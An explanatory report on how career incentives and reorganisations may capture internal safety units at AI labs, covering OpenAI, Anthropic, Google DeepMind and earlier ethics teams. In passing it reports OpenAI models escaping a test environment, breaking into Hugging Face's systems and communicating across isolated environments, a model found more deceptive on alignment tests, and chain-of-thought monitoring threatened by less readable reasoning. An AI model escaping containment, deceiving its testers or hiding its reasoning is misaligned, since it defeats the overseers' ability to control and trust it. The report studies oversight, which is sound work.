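# Career incentives, staffing and capture of safety units in AI labs

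## What is an independent safety unit, and what would it mean for it to be captured?

A safety unit is a team or committee inside an AI developer that assesses the risks of the developer's models and can advise on, delay or block their training or release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies, known as frontier labs, that build the most capable general AI models. Each has at least one safety unit and publishes rules for its work. The employees who do the day-to-day assessment are meant to check the chief executive and senior managers, who usually hire, pay and promote them and can dismiss them. People in banking, auditing and nuclear power have long asked whether staff can judge honestly under that arrangement, and much of the best evidence comes from those fields.

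### From a test result to a release

In August 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra. Its results in programming and cybersecurity were so strong that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its tightened security rules and promised to ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model before release.

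Under the framework, several groups contribute to an announcement of that kind, each with a different job. Staff first run automated tests, and for each test they have set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report. When the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo described the process in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), a Preparedness team did this work. OpenAI has since dissolved that team, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated news summary.

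The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of senior OpenAI staff. The SAG weighs the report's scores with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, and may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study. It also reads a second document on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose other conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

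The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person can accept the remaining risk, reject the SAG's advice, or decide without the SAG's participation. The framework states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

That committee has gained power since OpenAI wrote the framework. In October 2025 the company completed a restructuring into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) overseen by a nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, the committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, including halting a release. The SAG's position is less secure because its authority to judge thresholds and safeguards comes from the Preparedness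 Framework, which is voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework, which OpenAI can be penalised for breaching under Californian law, omits the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards.

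OpenAI also announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older text, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so it is unclear whether all of them are. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

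Anthropic's process differs mainly in who makes the final decision. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The procedure has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

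The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body above the company whose members have no financial interest in it, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument that Anthropic's own models add relatively little danger given the models rivals already have.

Google DeepMind is the least specific of the three. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it can publicly release a model that has reached one of the listed danger levels only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For risks from AI that does AI research or escapes human control, the same rule covers high-risk use inside the company. Presumably that function is the Launch Review forum, which, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), approves Google DeepMind's model releases.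 Google's description of the forum doesn't name its members or the people who choose them. A separate council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the longer-term risks of artificial general intelligence. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

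### Formal power and personal independence

Formal power is what an office allows its holder to do: veto a release, delay it, demand documents, or take a concern to the board. Personal independence is the holder's protection from reprisal for her judgments. A person can easily have one without the other. A reviewer with a full veto might be moved to another team the quarter after she uses it. A tenured professor can denounce a release without risking her salary, but she has no formal power to stop it.

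The published frameworks deal mostly with formal power. In 2024, Caputo criticized OpenAI's framework because leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), nothing protected its members from removal, and the board relied on the SAG for the information it would need to overrule the chief executive. The chief executive therefore controlled the membership of the group that was supposed to act as a counterbalance. Under the 2025 version, leadership still appoints the members and the chair, for one-year terms, and no clause limits their removal. Caputo proposes borrowing protections from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors a president cannot dismiss at will. He concedes that this would slow a lab down somewhat and sacrifice some of the benefits of speed.

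Anthropic has put more protections for individual staff in writing. Staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to at least one board member. These promises cover people who report breaches. It is unclear whether the promise against retaliation would also cover a reviewer who alleges no breach but argues that a model is too dangerous to release.

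Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is more detached from the company than a SAG member. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. His colleagues are less detached, since every other director of the nonprofit sits on both boards. In court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company.

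### The five ties

Five ties connect a member of a safety unit to the leadership: hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the next job.

A safety unit can be captured through hiring, before it has assessed anything. Whoever picks the reviewers also picks, within limits, their opinions about how dangerous the models are, and so never has to press them to change their minds.

Technology companies often pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which rises and falls in value with the company. Employees come to own a grant of equity in stages, which is called vesting, and normally lose the unvested part if they leave. If a grant vests in four equal yearly parts, someone who resigns after one year gives up three quarters of it. A reviewer with equity may therefore lose money if a delay lowers the company's value, and she loses more if she resigns over the matter.

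Besides job titles, leadership decides who gets larger teams, interesting projects and computing time. It also has milder options than dismissal. It can dissolve a unit and keep its staff, or move the unit's head elsewhere. In 2024, for example, OpenAI reassigned its head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. A reassignment can have ordinary reasons, which is part of why this tie between leadership and a safety unit is hard to study.

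The next job matters because safety specialists often move between AI companies. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, went to Anthropic and then to the start-up Thinking Machines. It is not obvious whether the prospect of another job makes staff more or less willing to raise concerns, since a reputation for obstruction could put off some employers but one for candour could attract others.

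None of these ties depends on threats. A reviewer who knows who approves her bonus can adjust her judgments without anyone asking her to.

### Three forms of capture

An oversight body is captured when it serves the interests or adopts the outlook of those it is supposed to check. The term comes from the study of government regulators and does not imply corrupt intent.

In the crudest form of capture, a reviewer softens a finding in exchange for a promotion, a bonus or a good reference. The bargain can stay unspoken, but the reviewer knows at some level that she isn't reporting what she believes.

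A reviewer can judge fairly and still depend on the people she is checking for information, because they decide what she sees. Changing her employer does not solve this, as the embedded evaluators at OpenAI illustrate. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab, with access to its systems or staff, but is employed by an outside organisation. OpenAI announced such arrangements with four organisations in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

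The terms of access are narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for such work exist yet.

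Boards have the same difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating across supposedly separate test environments as early as May. Not For Private Gain notes that it is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. If no one did, the committee could not have acted on them, whatever its powers.

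The third form is cultural capture, a term the legal scholar James Kwak used to explain why American financial regulators were lenient before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators favoured the positions of people they identified with, looked up to or knew socially, without needing to be offered anything. Labs have good conditions for this because reviewers and developers tend to share training, an office and friends, and many joined because they believed in the company's mission. Cultural capture is also the hardest form to recognise from the inside, because captured reviewers sincerely believe in their own judgements.

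### What would count as evidence

Calling a reviewer captured means claiming that, on the same evidence, she would have reached a different conclusion if her pay, job, sources or friendships had not depended on the people she was checking. Nobody can observe what one person would have concluded in other circumstances, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. Researchers can give the same file to reviewers with and without a financial stake and compare their conclusions. An investigator can check whether conclusions softened between the draft and final assessments after a meeting with leadership, without any new test results. Changing a danger threshold just after a model reaches it, for no scientific reason, would also suggest capture.

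The direction of a unit's mistakes is weaker evidence of capture than it seems. A model released too early can cause visible harm, whereas a needless delay leaves little trace, so even an unbiased unit's known mistakes would mostly favour release. The number of vetoes is also limited evidence. The two delays Kolter testified to suggest that his committee is more than a formality, but without knowing which models it delayed and what the company lost by waiting, one cannot say whether it has ever stopped something leadership badly wanted.

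A safety unit's disagreement with a critic is not evidence that the unit has been captured. If disagreement were enough to show capture, a unit could prove its independence only by agreeing with its most worried critic. Experts differ widely on how dangerous AI models are, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. A reviewer may have thought the risks were low for years before she joined the lab.

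Astra shows why it matters who reached which conclusion. OpenAI later designated the model as Critical, against its own short-term commercial interest, which is evidence against the idea that its testers were skewing their results in its favor. When a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon, although the framework still didn't specify those safeguards. Not For Private Gain describes the framework as failing at its purpose, which seems fair.

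This is not yet evidence about the safety unit, because leadership made the final decision. If the SAG endorsed these steps against its own reading of the tests, that would suggest capture. If it objected and leadership overruled it, the unit was independent but weak. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, has the same limitation as evidence. According to ITPro, it alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If a court agreed, that would establish what the company's priorities were, but not whether its reviewers had changed their findings to fit them.

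## What happened to the responsible-AI teams at Google, Microsoft and Twitter?

Large technology companies employed people to find fault with their own AI several years before the frontier labs set up today's safety units. These responsible-AI teams mostly studied harms such as discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risks, and they usually had to persuade product managers because they couldn't overrule them. But like today's safety units, they depended on company leadership for their pay, promotions and continued existence. Between December 2020 and November 2023, Google forced out the two leaders of one such team, and Microsoft, Twitter and Meta each disbanded one.

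### Google

Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images, formed Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She was already well known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on Black women than on white men. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, puts the team at a dozen or so people. Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher at the Google Brain lab in Jeff Dean's research division. Google's other responsible-AI teams had closer ties to the business.

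The team helped convince Google to restrict a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, which left potential revenue to Microsoft and Amazon. But the team lacked its own resources to change products, and Mitchell sometimes coded safeguards herself because engineers weren't available.

In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender on the dangers of large language models. The paper was a review of earlier findings about the energy used in training and about biases in collections of web text too large for anyone to check. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine. In October, Dean told Gebru that he would learn from reading the draft.

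In late November Megan Kacholia, Bengio's manager, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her about a week. Kacholia sent Bengio a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not hand it over. By Gebru's account, the list suggested no specific edits and complained that the paper was too bleak. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and made the process more open. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had time to settle her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of that email.

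Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her email and Dean's reply to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He said Google accepted Gebru's decision to leave. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before starting it, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and had received only requests for updates from those departments in two months. More than 1,400 Google employees protested, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

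The order to withdraw the paper is better evidence of capture than the dispute over whether Gebru was "fired". Missing citations are an ordinary reason to revise a paper, and the conference later accepted this one. Quality control does not seem to require managers to keep the written objections from the author. Gebru's removal has more possible causes. She had given her managers an ultimatum and criticised the company to hundreds of colleagues, after two years of disputes over its treatment of women and Black employees. Simonite reports that some people also suspected a turf war with responsible-AI teams closer to the products.

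Mitchell believed discrimination had played a part. She wrote a script to retrieve notes on alleged incidents from her work email, and Google suspended her in January 2021. Google fired her on 19 February and told Axios that she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Bengio soon left for Apple.

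On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google also told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure. It withheld the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). KTVZ reported that Google said human resources would review "sensitive" exits, the company would more than double its staff working on retention, and progress on diversity would count in senior executives' performance reviews. Gebru responded that Google was now promising some of the things she had presumably lost her job for requesting, according to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*.

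Google combined its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, an engineering executive, and promised researchers firmer guidance on its priorities. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. This seems to reduce the researchers' independence, since it gives product teams more influence over research into their own products. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had already complained that company lawyers played down the problems described in another paper on language models and deleted references to Google's own technology. If his account is right, this is the clearest sign of capture in the episode, because the lawyers softened the paper's conclusions without new evidence.

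Google says it kept hundreds of people on responsible AI after the dispute. Google DeepMind's releases now go through the Launch Review forum.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 employees at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It belonged to the Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules. Former employees told the newsletter Platformer that the Ethics and Society team helped product teams work out what those rules meant for a given design.

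Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that in 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, which was built on an OpenAI model. The team found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

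In October 2022 Microsoft reduced the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a meeting recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said that the team was evolving and would not disappear. On 6 March 2023 he called the remaining members to a meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

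Microsoft replied that it had spent six years adding people to responsible-AI work in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI risks after the cut, including that office. An adviser inside a product team can catch a problem while the design is still easy to change, but she may also report to the manager whose launch she needs to delay.

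### Twitter and Meta

Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director, led Twitter's team for Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability. The team built tools for finding bias and studied which posts the company's algorithms amplified. Twitter let the team publish unflattering results, but before the takeover, Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* observed that any executive or board member could easily argue against paying for such work.

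Elon Musk took control of Twitter in late October 2022. Chowdhury said, in remarks reported by ForkLog, that the responsible-AI team had paused its work in anticipation and had clear instructions not to rock the boat. The team was gone within about a week, as Joan Deitchman, one of its senior managers, confirmed. The total number of staff is unclear, but Gizmodo found about half a dozen members who posted that they had been laid off. Chowdhury later told Wired, in comments excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that people misread ethics teams' scientific work as part of a "woke liberal agenda". Her account describes the mood around the takeover but doesn't establish why Musk's managers cut the team.

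Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in stages. It first moved the team out of the central AI division to report to Social Impact, a department that builds tools for nonprofits. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said the central structure made it hard to turn machine learning into marketable applications (*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*). In November 2023 Meta split the team up, sending most members to generative AI and others to infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the members would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company, as IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reports. Meta had also closed a separate Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

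### Were the teams singled out?

Critics often cite these cases together as proof that companies get rid of their internal critics. This claim could mean that the companies cut ethics staff more deeply than other staff, or that they cut ethics staff because of what those staff had found.

The figures on how deeply these teams were cut are poor. At Twitter, Musk laid off roughly half the workforce. If he had chosen people at random, a team of six would have been eliminated entirely about one time in 64, and a larger team less often. But companies usually cut by function, so the calculation mainly shows that someone decided to drop the whole team. Amnesty International USA (2022) noted that Twitter had reportedly laid off its human rights team as well, which suggests that the new leadership put little value on this sort of work. Showing that it treated ethics staff worse than others would require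 knowing how many other specialist teams were eliminated entirely.

Microsoft eliminated the last seven or so Ethics and Society jobs during a round of 10,000 cuts. It didn't publish a breakdown by team, but some other teams were also cut, including the team behind the virtual-reality platform AltspaceVR, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023). An earlier, larger reduction in October is more revealing because it came three months before Microsoft announced the layoffs. By then the team had shrunk by about three quarters from its peak, and Montgomery's stated reason was pressure to ship products.

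Meta is the best counterexample. When it laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its workforce, in November 2022, it cut all 50 members of Probability, a machine-learning research team with no ethics role, as VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* reports. A year later it reassigned the Responsible AI staff, so layoff rates can't be used to judge that decision.

Google is the only one of these companies where there is good evidence that leadership reacted to a particular finding. Managers there ordered a named author to withdraw a named paper, and there were no mass layoffs that could offer another explanation. At Microsoft and Meta, the simpler explanation is that leadership moved people to get products out faster. This is less sinister than punishment, but it may affect the remaining staff in much the same way, because an employee who sees her unit shrink for not helping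 with launches has a reason to help with them more.

### Who bears the risk of raising a problem

Two interview studies describe what this work was like for the people doing it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), by Rakova, Yang and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019, before the dispute at Google. Chowdhury, then at the consultancy Accenture, co-wrote it. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, above all from bad press.

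Some volunteers investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release. This sometimes put their careers at risk, because it took time from the work on which their managers judged them. Interviewees most commonly said that their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue, and several volunteers couldn't work out how to fit other work into a performance review. One data scientist saw ethical problems but said more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny. A few people spoke of stress. Some had left their organisations by October 2020, but Rakova and colleagues don't say how many and have no comparison group, so this could be normal turnover.

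For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology and consulting firms, and identified three obstacles to ethics work. Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. Companies rewarded teams for revenue or user numbers, while the benefit of an ethics intervention was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

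Together these obstacles shift attention from the product to the person who raises a concern about it. When no rule requires a review, someone has to volunteer the objection, often just before launch, and that person then looks like the cause of the delay. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch, because people at the top had no incentive to. An interviewee called Sam (all the names are pseudonyms) said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected that he would be the one to spot a serious problem around a launch and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several participants thought the pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, and many cited Gebru's exit as a warning.

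Some staff adapted how they spoke to product teams. Kate, who had worked in several such roles, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with them and presented her suggestions as ways to make a better product. This was sensible and often worked, but it made problems harder to raise when they couldn't be presented as product defects. Ethics staff also tended to spend their effort on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't. The teams that most needed checking could therefore get the least scrutiny, even if no one falsified a finding.

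Both studies rely on people's accounts of their own jobs, and both recruited partly through personal referrals, which may have favoured people with similar frustrations. The bias could also run the other way, because people with the most to lose may be missing. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who took part refused to be recorded. Neither study measured how often someone who raised a problem was later demoted or dismissed, so they show that staff felt the risk was personal but not how large it was.

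The findings carry over to the frontier labs only in part. A safety unit with a set place in the release process doesn't have to ask to be involved. A minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees already had a similar arrangement, with compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project and committee approval for sensitive products, and they mostly liked it. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran after their interviews, several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees with whistleblower protection to board members, to have a veto that no other consideration could override. Neither Google's Ethical AI team nor Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had anything close to that.

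## What has happened to the safety units of the frontier labs since 2023?

Unlike the earlier ethics teams at Google and Microsoft, the frontier labs' safety units have a written role in decisions about training and release. This hasn't made them much more stable. OpenAI's record is the best documented. Since 2023 the company has closed three teams that worked on long-term risks and may have closed a fourth. It has also dismissed five employees who were or had been on its safety teams, accusing them of leaking or mishandling information.

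### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. Such research needs a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and OpenAI promised the team a share.

In 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's team 20% of the compute it had secured by the date of the announcement, spread over four years. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes this as 20% of the company's total compute. The difference grows as OpenAI buys more chips. If its stock quadrupled, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be only a twentieth of the new one. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI hasn't published how much the team received, so outsiders can't tell how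 far it fell short. The announcement also set no yearly amounts, so ten months into the four years, the team would have found it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

The team had been losing people for months. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from it to research on reasoning. The company accused both of leaking, but Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI used the leak as a pretext and fired him for taking security concerns to the board, a claim that the blogger thezvi finds credible. Even if sharing the document was a breach, OpenAI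 may have fired him for another reason.

Some of the departing staff may also have left, or lost favour, because they had been on the losing side of a fight over who ran the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Sutskever reportedly played a key role in removing Altman before changing sides, and Aschenbrenner was Sutskever's ally. Transformer found that Aschenbrenner, Leike and two others who left in 2024 appeared not to have signed the letter. The fight was partly about whether the board could trust Altman, so it is hard to separate from safety.

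Transformer counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety, including the two dismissals. Not all of them gave reasons. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

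OpenAI closed the team within days of Leike's resignation and said it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research. That can be a sensible way to organise research, but the team had already shrunk. Of the ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for Superalignment research, only three still worked at OpenAI. The departures therefore partly caused the closure, although Leike's complaint about compute suggests that leadership had been neglecting the team before he left.

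### The reorganisations after Superalignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had advised on whether the company and society were prepared for AI as capable as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. In February 2026 OpenAI also dissolved Mission Alignment, a small team meant to keep the company's work in line with its stated mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by August.

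OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, changed heads repeatedly. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other research in 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later held the post, left it in spring 2025. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. By August OpenAI had moved him to work on AI systems that can improve themselves. Each move may have had a good reason, but a head of Preparedness sometimes has to tell colleagues that their model isn't ready, which is presumably easier after several years in the job.

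In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whom the company had made vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack more than a week after the change, so the change was not a reaction to public anger over the attack.

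Putting safety under research may help staff catch problems earlier, as may placing ethics advisers in product teams. But it also makes one executive responsible for both making progress and checking it. If the two conflict, Glaese can decide between them herself, and the chief executive and board may never learn of the disagreement.

A few weeks later, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial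 Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

The two accounts are closer than they look. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job over it. The dispute is over whether specialists in separate teams who share a boss still count as a team. For a safety unit, it matters more who combines the specialists' findings. A model's skill at hacking might make its knowledge of biology more dangerous, yet two specialists could each find their own part of the risk acceptable. Jain may combine the findings herself, but OpenAI's statement doesn't make that clear.

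One later decision suggests that the safety staff still had influence. On 28 September, two months after the reported breakup, OpenAI cancelled the release of a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of bad test results. Jain reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny at the time, so this doesn't show what it would do in a quieter year.

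Adnkronos argues that the series of closures is hard to dismiss as coincidence. That seems right, but much of the rest of OpenAI was changing too. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten other prominent people who left the company in 2026. Three had jobs related to safety or ethics: Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. The other seven included the chief revenue officer, the chief operating officer and the head of robotics. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which often leads companies to simplify their structure. So, as at Twitter, it is hard to tell whether leadership singled out safety staff.

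### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three describe their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he co-wrote its safety strategy. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested whether models followed their developers' intentions. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. A petition calling for pacing was signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

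Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety staff can read these for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Developers could build models that do more of their thinking without writing it down. Such models might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. Before joining OpenAI, the two led a paper, with authors from several labs, on why companies should preserve this kind of monitoring.

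The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by the Hindustan Times. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

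OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

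On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being behind the leak and wanted to read the messages the three had exchanged with him on Signal. Some of those chats were set to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

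By their own accounts, the company gave them different reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.
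- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she asked for its removal almost a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately.

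Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three say they never shared any outside the company.

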